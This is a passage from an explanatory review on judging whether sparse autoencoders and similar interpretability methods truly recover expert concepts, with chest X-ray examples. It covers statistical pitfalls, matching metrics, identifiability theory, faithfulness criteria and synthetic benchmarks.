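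Karvonen and colleagues also use a second measure, board reconstruction, which allows for several features per property. For each property, such as a knight on f3, they collect every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. They then predict the property in 1,000 other games whenever any of those features fires. The best chess dictionaries score 0.85 on this measure. The whole improvement over the coverage score of 0.48 can't be attributed to combining features, because the two measures are different tasks, as *From States to Dynamics* (2026) explains. Coverage gives each property equal weight, while reconstruction pools all the squares, so common properties count for more.

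Combining features also makes a chance match more likely, because a dictionary of 1,024 features contains about 524,000 pairs and 178 million groups of three.

### Picking the best of many

A feature that fires at random, like a coin flip, has a 1 in 2¹⁰ (1 in 1,024) chance of agreeing with the labels on all of ten images. A dictionary of 16,384 such features will contain about 16 that match the labels perfectly. If an analyst shows only those 16, they will look like excellent detectors.

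A perfect match on twenty images would be unlikely by chance, but analysts usually search for more than one concept. Trying 100 concepts at five thresholds each makes about 8 million comparisons. If these were independent, around eight would be perfect by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake on a language model with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual significance level. A statistical correction removes such results.

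A more direct remedy is to pick the best feature on one set of images and report its score on a held-out set. The 16 lucky features would agree with only about half of the new labels. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of protein models, selects the best feature for each concept on validation data and reports its F1 on test data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses three separate sets: one to train the SAE, one to decide what each feature means and one to test that meaning. All of a patient's X-rays should be in the same set. Otherwise, a feature that responds to one patient's anatomy or drain could seem to pass the held-out test.

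Testing on held-out data rules out matches that arose by luck, but some of the matches that remain can still be misleading. If X-rays with effusion have different activations from those without, almost any direction in the network's activations will separate them slightly, and it will do so again on new X-rays. The remedy is to run the same search on a random or untrained dictionary of the same size and subtract its score from the real dictionary's. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) builds a more specific comparison using knockoffs, which are artificial features that are correlated with each other in the same way as the real ones but have no true link to the label. Comparing real features with knockoffs makes it possible to limit the share of false discoveries, which a fixed correlation threshold does not do.

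### A matching procedure for groups of features

Klotz and colleagues designed a procedure that accounts for splitting and subtracts a random baseline. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, with 128 to 4,096 features, on the activations of two general-purpose image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Their expert concepts were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, from the CUB dataset, and 80 kinds of object from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

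Their algorithm, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), treats a feature as firing whenever its score is above zero. It builds a group of features for each concept:

1. List all the images that show the concept as "uncaught".
2. Choose the feature whose firings agree best with the uncaught images.
3. Add it to the group, and remove the images it catches from the list. The group fires whenever any of its features does.
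4. Repeat until the group has its maximum number of features, normally three. Stop earlier if a new feature would not raise the group's F1, and leave that feature out.

For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

A feature in a group can afford to miss cases that another feature will catch, but its false alarms become the group's false alarms.

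Of the same 200 effusions, feature A fires on 120, and feature B fires on 110 of those 120. Feature C fires on 70 of the other 80 and on 10 X-rays without effusion. A and B have the best individual scores, but together they detect only 120 effusions, for an F1 of 0.75. FBMP starts with A, then adds C because B detects none of the remaining 80 effusions. Together, A and C detect 190 effusions with 10 false positives, for an F1 of 0.95.

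The final score, MATCHScore, is the group's F1 averaged over all concepts. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets with the same procedure. The untrained score rose steadily with dictionary size for both networks and both datasets, so without the subtraction, a larger dictionary would score higher even if it had learned nothing.

FBMP consistently found better matches than choosing one feature per concept. Grouping the features with the best individual scores worked badly. For a 256-feature Matryoshka SAE trained on the scenes, groups of ten chosen this way had an adjusted score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for FBMP. Even with FBMP, the SAEs scored well below linear probes, so the networks' activations contained information about the concepts that the SAEs did not isolate, even in groups of three features.

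Some of the shortfall comes from the labels. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds that most strongly activated the matched features were orange but lacked the label, because the orange was on their undersides. The features responded to the colour but not to its position. For "purple underparts", which very few birds in the dataset have, none of the top four images showed it.

### Testing a match by editing the image

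A feature can match a label because it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept. In one of Klotz and colleagues' SAEs, the feature that best matched "sports ball" activated most strongly on four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Labels alone may not reveal this, since most pictures of tennis contain a ball.

Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in a single concept. For the birds, they gave an image editor one photograph to change and another showing the attribute to copy, such as a spotted breast. For the scenes, the editor removed every instance of one kind of object. The researchers checked bird edits by eye only if a classifier had flagged them as doubtful, and they kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs. They kept 2,534 of 9,000 scene pairs, all of which they had checked. The bird pairs are less reliable, since the researchers rejected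 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs in a blind check.

If an edit turns a solid breast into a spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) counts +1 when a group switches on, −1 when it switches off and 0 when it does not change:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average for the attribute the edit adds, and Δrem is the average for the one it removes. Suppose that over 100 pairs the "spotted" group switches on 60 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" group switches on 10 times and off 50 times. Then Δadd is 0.55, Δrem is −0.4, and the TAPAScore is 0.95. The maximum score is 2 for the birds but only 1 for the scenes, where the edits add nothing, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable.

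As a check on the metrics themselves, Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. MATCHScore dropped clearly, and TAPAScore fell to almost zero. Three metrics from earlier work did not separate the conditions reliably:

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity score (MS) | How similar the images that activate a feature are to each other | Changed little on either dataset |
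| Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) | How well a predictor can link features to attributes | Changed little on the birds, but did drop on the scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether images with similar activations also have similar SAE features | Higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over a whole dictionary, which its designers did not intend. Benson and colleagues did find a small difference on AlphaEarth between the average for trained SAEs (0.46 to 0.47) and the average for an SAE with a fixed random dictionary (0.44). A feature that fires equally everywhere would score 0.26, so most of the trained SAEs' improvement over that level came from sparsity rather than from learned directions.

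Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations of the birds, the adjusted matching score rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes, matching improved with size for all four kinds of SAE, but TAPAScore eventually fell for every kind except Matryoshka. The fall was milder with DINOv2. TAPAScore possibly fell because a larger dictionary offers more features like the tennis one, which follow a concept's usual surroundings, and the edit removes the ball but leaves the tennis court. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

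A group matched to one concept should also not respond when a different concept changes. When an edit changed one attribute, the groups matched to unrelated attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% seems high for an edit meant to change only one attribute. Errors by the image editor may explain some of these switches.

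TAPAScore is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the concept in the image changes the feature. But it tests only what the feature encodes, not whether the network uses it, and Klotz and colleagues did not measure any effect on a network's predictions. In the toy network whose effusion output depends only on the tube, adding fluid to an X-ray would switch the fluid feature on and removing the fluid would switch it off, so the feature would get a perfect score even though the network's output would not change.

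### What a claim of rediscovery should state

A paper that claims to have rediscovered expert concepts should list every concept the researchers looked for, including those they did not find. They should write the list before looking at the features, because a list written afterwards can leave out the failures. The results still depend on which concepts they choose. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions, even in chess.

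The paper should also give the threshold at which a feature fires, the score that counts as a match, and how common each concept is in the test data. It should say which data the researchers used to choose the features, the thresholds and the dictionary. Beattie and colleagues, for example, trained their SAEs without the concept labels but used labels from the training split to choose which SAE's dictionary to report. They scored it on a different split, which keeps the test fair.

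A baseline should use the same dictionary size and search as the method being tested, and include several random runs. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 runs are enough to show significance at the usual 5% level, since a result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21. The scores of linear probes can serve as the ceiling.

Coverage shows what share of the expert concepts the features matched. In an invented example for chest X-rays, 6 of 14 findings listed in advance had a feature with an F1 of at least 0.5 on X-rays from patients whose images were not used to choose the features or thresholds. Untrained SAEs of the same size reached that score for at most 2 findings in any of 20 runs, and linear probes reached it for 12. A reader could conclude that the SAE did better than chance, but that no single feature is a good match for about half of the findings that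 probes can read from the network.

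## What theory says about recovery and faithfulness

F1 and similar scores measure how well a feature matches a concept after the method has run, but not whether there was reason to expect the method to find that concept. Statisticians address that question by asking whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions together allow only one answer.

### Why good reconstruction is not enough

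Discovery methods look for a table of scores Z and a dictionary D whose product reproduces the activations H. Take any square table R that has an inverse. Inserting R and R⁻¹ between Z and D changes nothing, because they cancel:

H = ZD = (ZR)(R⁻¹D)

The new table of scores ZR and the new dictionary R⁻¹D together reproduce the activations exactly as well as Z and D do. The effusion and drain example contains one such swap. If the rows of R are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the features (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) become SVD's directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), and the scores (2, 1) become (3, 1). There are infinitely many choices of R, so a low reconstruction error cannot show that a dictionary is the right one.

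The distribution of the scores doesn't always help either. Suppose that two factors, z₁ and z₂, vary independently across X-rays, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so (u, v) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). On a scatter plot, the X-rays form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. If z₁ is the amount of fluid and z₂ the size of the heart, unlabelled X-rays, however many there are, cannot show that these are the real factors and that u and v are mixtures.

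With other distributions, the rotation can be detected. If both factors are spread evenly between two limits, the plot is a square, and rotating it gives a diamond, in which u and v are no longer independent. If each factor is usually zero, most of the points lie along the two axes. A typical point then has one non-zero score on the original factors but two on the rotated ones, a difference that sparse methods rely on.

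*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a more general result by allowing curved transformations as well as rotations. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be recombined in infinitely many ways so that every new factor depends on every old one, yet the new factors have the same distribution as the old. Both sets can generate exactly the same images. An unsupervised method is given only the images, so if it separates one set of factors, it must mix up the other.

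Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state these assumptions. They do not conclude that recovery is hopeless in practice. When they trained more than 12,000 models, the random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels.

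Their theorem concerns methods that learn a representation from scratch. A method that explains a trained network has an easier task if the network already represents the concepts as directions, because the method then only has to undo linear mixing.

### Conditions that guarantee recovery

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study this easier task in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* They assume that a list of true components z generates each image and the image's activation is a fixed linear mixture of those components. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to return each of them separately, possibly in a different order or on a different scale.

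PCA does this if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the activations. Leemann and colleagues think the right angles are unlikely in practice. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, works for components at any angle. But the true components must be independent, and at most one can be Gaussian, because two would produce the round cloud.

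Real concepts are rarely independent, so Leemann and colleagues also considered how the components change the image. If small changes to different components alter different pixels, as with a bird's wings and head, a method can search for directions whose gradients cover separate parts of the image. This identifies the components even if they are correlated, as long as the network does not respond to changes that no component could cause. Under a weaker condition, the components can alter the same pixels if their patterns of change are at right angles, but the relative strengths of those changes must then differ between images. Otherwise "left sky" and "right sky" would fit as well as "upper sky" and "lower sky".

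These results assume no more components than dimensions. SAEs assume more components than dimensions, and the guarantees for them depend on sparsity. Suppose that every activation contains at most k features, and that every group of 2k features is linearly independent, which means that no feature in the group is a weighted sum of the others. Then only one set of scores can produce a given activation. If two different sets did, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k features that equals zero even though some of the weights are not zero, and linear independence rules this out.

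For example, add the features (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) to the effusion and drain features. The activation (2, 2, 2) now has two explanations that are equally sparse:

(2, 2, 2) = (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

The activation doesn't show whether the X-ray contains effusion and a drain or the other two features. With k = 2, every group of four features would have to be linearly independent, which is impossible in three dimensions.

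Checking every group is impractical for a large dictionary. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest cosine similarity between any two features, ignoring its sign (0 for right angles, 1 for the same line). The scores are unique if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) applies this threshold to artificial data, where recovery got worse once more features were active than the threshold allows. The effusion and drain features have a cosine similarity of 0.2, so their threshold is 3, and any activation that contains one or both has a unique explanation.

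Practical SAEs are far from meeting the conditions for this guarantee. For an SAE with 4,096 features, 768 dimensions and 40 active features per input, the test requires μ to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions always include a pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.03, so no SAE of this size can pass.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), whose SAEs in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* have these dimensions, replace the requirement with one that covers only combinations of features that actually occur. They prove that two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data will end up with nearly the same dictionary and scores under four conditions:

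- Both reproduce the activations well.
- Features that the data bring together are nearly at right angles.
- Features occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
- The scores within each combination vary enough.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable scores. Two SAEs could learn the same four features from the example above and still explain (2, 2, 2) differently. They found something similar when they trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different random seeds on real activations from the image network DINOv2. The matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, but the sets of features active on the same input had an IoU of only 0.52. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, the IoU was 0.40.

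If two runs produce substantially different concepts, at least one of them has not recovered the true concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both runs can contain the same error. Feature absorption is a likely example, since the sparsity objective rewards it in every run.

Even when a unique answer exists, training may not find it. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) introduced what they believe is the first SAE training procedure with a proof that it recovers the true features. The proof assumes that activations follow the paper's statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative mixture of features.

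All of these guarantees require concepts to combine linearly in the activations. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that training a classifier can produce this arrangement. They assume that the probabilities of the labels depend on weighted sums of the concepts z. If the layer has enough dimensions to hold all the combinations of concepts that affect the labels, the activation of an optimal network is

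h(z) = Az + ν(z)

Az is a linear mixture of the concepts, and ν(z) is a remainder that can take any form without affecting the output. If the layer has too few dimensions, the best arrangement is generally curved, and even the linear mixture is lost.

Zhou and Klindt then apply the sparsity condition to A. This gives a guarantee for individual concepts, but the number of labels limits it. A classifier that chooses among five diagnoses has at most four independent directions that affect its output. If there are more than four concepts, the guarantee holds only when no image contains more than two of them. The guarantee also excludes any concept that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the lettering in the corner of an X-ray.

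### What each SAE assumes about concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that an SAE's design determines which concepts it can isolate. A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose mild, moderate and severe eye disease lie in that order along a line in the activations. A flat boundary can separate the mild or the severe cases from the rest, but a feature that is active on the moderate cases will also be active on the mild or the severe ones.

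Whether a TopK feature is active depends on the other features, which makes its boundaries more flexible. But TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also assumes that they all have the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of features for every input. Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which scores an activation by its distance from learned reference points. For one concept in artificial data, the best SpaDE feature had an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU features reached at most 0.5. However, SpaDE assumes that distance separates the concepts, and the experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas an X-ray can show several findings at once.

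The choice of geometry also affects what counts as recovery. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that form curved shapes in the activations. A group of features can capture such a shape by spanning a flat space that contains it or by marking points along it. Features that mark points along the range from small to large effusions would be an example of feature splitting.

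### Findings that occur together

Atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, often accompanies pleural effusion because the fluid around the lung presses on it. This correlation makes every condition that could guarantee recovery of the two concepts less likely to hold.

| Approach | What it requires | Difficulty with effusion and atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated concepts at right angles | The two findings are correlated |
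| ICA | Independent concepts | One makes the other more likely |
| Disjoint image regions | Each concept changes different pixels | Both can whiten the base of the lung |
| Sparse dictionaries | Distinct directions and varied combinations | They can look alike, and one may rarely occur without the other |

If the two findings always occurred together in the same proportion, no unsupervised method could separate them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that, in theory, a few examples in which two concepts differ can be enough to separate them. But in their experiments on language models, even linear probes trained with labels became less accurate once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5.

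A preference for sparsity can worsen the problem by encouraging feature absorption. Suppose that 100 X-rays show effusion and 90 of them also show atelectasis. If a combined feature replaces the pure effusion feature on those 90, the effusion feature is active on only the other 10, a recall of 0.1, while the combined feature matches the labels for both findings. Renaming the features won't separate the findings on those 90 X-rays. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the general point that matching learned concepts to labels afterwards cannot work when the method has merged the concepts.

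Methods could still succeed on effusion and atelectasis, because the conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. However, the theory does not guarantee a match for effusion, so experiments are needed to establish one.

### From a match to faithfulness

Suppose that a method does find a feature that matches effusion. The argument that its explanation is therefore faithful needs four premises:

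1. The feature matches the experts' labels on new X-rays, and does so better than chance.
2. The match comes from how the network organises its activations, not just from patterns in the images.
3. The network uses the information in the feature to compute the output.
4. If the explanation is right about this concept, it is right about the others and about their importance.

Held-out data and random baselines can show that an explanation matches expert labels. Showing that the match comes from the network is harder, because effusion changes X-rays in similar ways from patient to patient. Clustering the raw images could group many of these X-rays together without using the network. An explanation based on those clusters might match the labels well but would contain no information about the network. Comparisons with untrained networks address part of this problem.

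The premise about use fails in the toy network whose effusion output depends only on the tube. In Zhou and Klindt's equation, the number that varies with the fluid is part of the remainder ν(z).

It is also risky to infer from one recovered concept that the whole explanation is faithful, because the concepts experts have labelled are not a random sample of what a network represents. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ensuring medical AI safety* that methods such as PCA and NMF are not guaranteed to find a direction for any particular artefact in the data. A method could therefore isolate effusion perfectly and still miss the drainage tube that determines the output.

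A faithful explanation can also fail to match expert concepts. Pahde and colleagues describe skin-cancer classifiers that associate band-aids with harmless lesions because the two often appear together in the training images. They also cite pneumonia classifiers whose predictions reflected the hospital system that took the X-ray, since the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. A correct explanation of these classifiers would include the band-aid or the hospital system, neither of which doctors accept as a diagnostic sign.

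Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An obviously strange explanation would at least give the judge a reason to doubt it.

They also show that a useful explanation can be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations, but the highlighted words would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), argues that plausibility is an aim of whoever gives the explanation, not a property of the explanation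 itself, and calls pursuing it in AI an ethical issue.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Researchers also disagree about what the argument is supposed to establish. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If one network uses fluid and another uses tubes, but both give the same output for every input, this assumption implies that their reasoning is the same. A method that explained one by fluid and the other by tubes would then be unfaithful, although a researcher who wants to know what happens inside each network would say it was right. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption but take no position on its merits.

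*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network adds 0.7 to its output if an X-ray shows fluid, a tube or both, and 0.2 if it shows an enlarged heart. Its output for an X-ray with all three is 0.9.

| Explanation | Output if only this finding remains | Output if only this finding is removed |
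|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The fluid explanation scores higher on a criterion called sufficiency because fluid alone preserves most of the output. The enlarged heart scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the output, whereas removing the fluid changes nothing while the tube is still there. Both results are accurate, but they measure different things.

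Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared requirement that has not been fully specified. An explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but an explanation such as "fluid" leaves open whether fluid was necessary, sufficient or merely influential. They express eight existing criteria as combinations of three choices: which altered inputs to test, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the explanation's purpose should guide these choices. For example, US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, so the rules for those notices help determine what a faithful explanation has to show.

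Their analysis covers explanations that score or select parts of the input, not dictionaries of features, but concept explanations have the same gap. "Effusion, 0.6" could mean that the output would fall without the effusion, or that effusion alone would keep it high. It could also be a claim about the steps inside the network, which none of the eight criteria covers. A fuller specification may therefore not settle the disagreement over concept explanations, because some researchers want an accurate account of how the output responds to changes, while others want an account of the computation itself.

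### How much a match should count

Once an analyst has chosen a definition, the value of a match depends on how often faithful and unfaithful explanations each produce one. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if faithful) / P(match if unfaithful)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an explanation is initially as likely to be faithful as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. The rates in this table are invented.

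| Match rate if faithful | Match rate if unfaithful | Likelihood ratio | Probability of faithfulness after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 38% |

The first two rows have the same match rate for faithful explanations, so the difference between them comes entirely from how often unfaithful explanations match. Papers that report only successful matches leave that rate out. In the last row, a match makes faithfulness less likely. This could happen with a network that relies heavily on shortcuts, because a faithful explanation would often include concepts such as a drain or a hospital, while an unfaithful one would include familiar findings from the images.

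Matching many concepts does not necessarily solve the problem. Ten independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability from 50% to 76%. But matches from one dictionary are unlikely to be independent. If the same structure in the X-rays produced all ten, they might provide little more evidence than one match.

Theory supports recovery most strongly as a minimum test. With the rates in the first row, faithful explanations fail to match 10% of the time and unfaithful ones 20%, so a failure lowers the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 33%, a much larger change than a match produces. Leemann and colleagues likewise argue that a method that cannot recover known components gives no sign of being reliable in practice. The test is fair only if the network encodes the concept, which a linear probe can help check.

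*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations written by language models. Larger models tended to produce better explanations. However, the sample was small, and a written explanation is very different from a dictionary of features.

A match could be much stronger evidence if the analyst first removed everything that cannot affect the output. Zhou and Klindt's equation suggests a way to do this at the last layer. The analyst would subtract ν(z), the part of each activation that the output weights map to zero, and run the discovery method on what remains. In the toy network, this would remove the fluid feature and leave the tube feature. But if nearly every patient with effusion had a tube, the tube feature would match the radiologists' labels for effusion, and an analyst who relied on the match would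 still mislabel it as effusion.

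## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a real network represents, so when a method fails to find a concept, the method may have missed it or the network may not represent it. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by building the data themselves. They choose a list of concepts, generate activations or inputs from it, run a discovery method that has no access to the list, and count how many of the concepts the method recovers.

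The effusion and drain example can illustrate this kind of experiment on a small scale. Suppose a researcher generates thousands of activations by adding random amounts of effusion, (2, 1, 0), and drain, (0, 1, 2), and counts a true feature as recovered if some learned feature has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A learned feature of (2, 1, 1) would recover effusion, with a similarity of 0.91. SVD's directions, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), would recover neither feature, even though they reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the closer direction, (1, 1, 1), has a similarity of only 0.77 with each feature.

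### Thousands of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this kind of experiment with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of them, in random amounts. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE, giving each dictionary exactly 3,200 features and setting the target number of active features to the true average of 20. No analyst of a real network has the advantage of knowing these numbers. The similarity cut-off of 0.8 was also strict, because two random directions in 100 dimensions have less than a one in ten trillion chance of being that similar.

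In one version, all 3,200 directions were equally common. In the other, their frequencies had a long tail, from about 1 in 16 activations down to 1 in 316,000.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three SAEs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonable. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeded because it strictly limits the number of active features for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Its success also shows that the theoretical guarantees are cautious. TopK succeeded with 20 active features, whereas the coherence test could guarantee a unique answer for no more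 than five, even if the 3,200 directions were spread out as well as possible.

With long-tailed frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, even though almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. This is possible because the most common 8% of the directions account for about 55% of all the activity in the data, and the most common 43% account for about 99%, so learning the rest would add little to the variance an SAE explains.

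SAEs may therefore miss rare diseases. If recovery followed frequency exactly, an SAE that recovered 8% of the directions would miss everything that appears in fewer than about 3% of activations, including pleural effusion if it had 200 cases in 10,000 X-rays. TopK would recover directions that appear in as few as about 1 in 1,100 activations, which still leaves out many conditions that a radiologist has to recognise. These cut-offs apply only to this simulation, and a rare disease that changes the activation a lot would be easier to find. But minimising average reconstruction error favours common features in any method, because a feature that is active a tenth as often contributes a tenth as much to the total. High coverage of common findings is therefore weak evidence about rare ones. An analyst could add more X-rays with rare diseases to the training data, but choosing them would require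 the labels that unsupervised methods are supposed to do without.

TopK's lead may not carry over to real networks. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the lead to the simplified data, because a TopK SAE trained on a language model did little better than versions with partly random weights.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

The random directions were active independently of each other, unlike most medical findings. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial dataset with more of the structure that researchers expect in real activations. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 of them form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent in the tree is, and features with the same parent exclude each other, as "small effusion" and "large effusion" would under "effusion".

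The recommended SAE has only 4,096 features because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real networks also represent more concepts than an SAE has features. It can therefore cleanly recover at most a quarter of the true features.

These experiments measure recovery in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the highest average cosine similarity that can be obtained by pairing each learned feature with a different true one. The other measure treats each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it most resembles and averages the F1 scores.

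Matryoshka SAEs did best on both, with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was there in a readable form. The true gap in coverage is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because the probes' average includes all 4,096 features, while the SAE's includes only true features that some learned feature resembles. A concept the SAE missed entirely doesn't lower its score, and two learned features that follow the same concept both count as successes.

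On this dataset, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best of the five kinds tested but recovered the features poorly. These SAEs choose features one at a time and subtract each from the activation before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features less well. They seem to use the accidental overlaps between directions to improve reconstruction.

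Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that struggles when every concept is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument is persuasive only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations, which is hard to check. For example, the amount of overlap is their estimate of what a billion features would cause in a small language model, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly they should be correlated.

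The ranking of methods also differs between papers. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same dataset. With 20 active features, TopK had the highest average similarity between true and learned features (0.64), followed by JumpReLU (0.44), BatchTopK (0.32) and Matryoshka (0.31). Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper, which did not include TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed how Matryoshka SAEs revive inactive features and tuned JumpReLU's starting values for this dataset, so training details may matter as much as the type of SAE. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, explained variance ranked the four SAEs in the same order as average similarity, but a high value did not guarantee high similarity. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with an average similarity of 0.32.

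### Testing the scores themselves

Researchers can also use known concepts to check the scores they rely on when the true concepts are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs on language models. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial dataset, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity.

He added an "oracle" whose dictionary consists of the 4,096 most common true features and whose scores are exactly right. He also added three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with the rows of its dictionary shuffled. A good score should rise with true recovery and be highest for the oracle.

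| Score | What it measures | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a probe limited to a few SAE features detects a concept | 0.70 with 1 feature, 0.49 with 16 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one concept harms only that concept's probe | −0.03 with 10 features, 0.60 with 500 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the features for an unwanted concept makes a biased probe less biased | 0.65 with 10 features, −0.64 with 500 |

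The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even at the standard setting of 10 features. At 500 features, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Chanin also found that on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, both SCR and TPP scores at 500 features declined as the SAEs trained. TPP was also noisy at small settings. With 50 features, the standard deviation across repeated runs on the same SAE was 23% of the average score. He recommends against using either score.

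Sparse probing is the closest of the three to matching features with expert labels, so its result is fairly reassuring. An SAE with a good single-feature detector for a concept tends to have recovered more of the true directions. But with 16 features, nearly every trained SAE detected individual concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. High accuracy from 16 features is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept.

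### What artificial activations leave out

Both artificial datasets model an activation as a sparse sum of fixed directions, the structure SAEs are designed to find. Neither includes concepts that form a curve, as a range of disease severity might. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to simulate.

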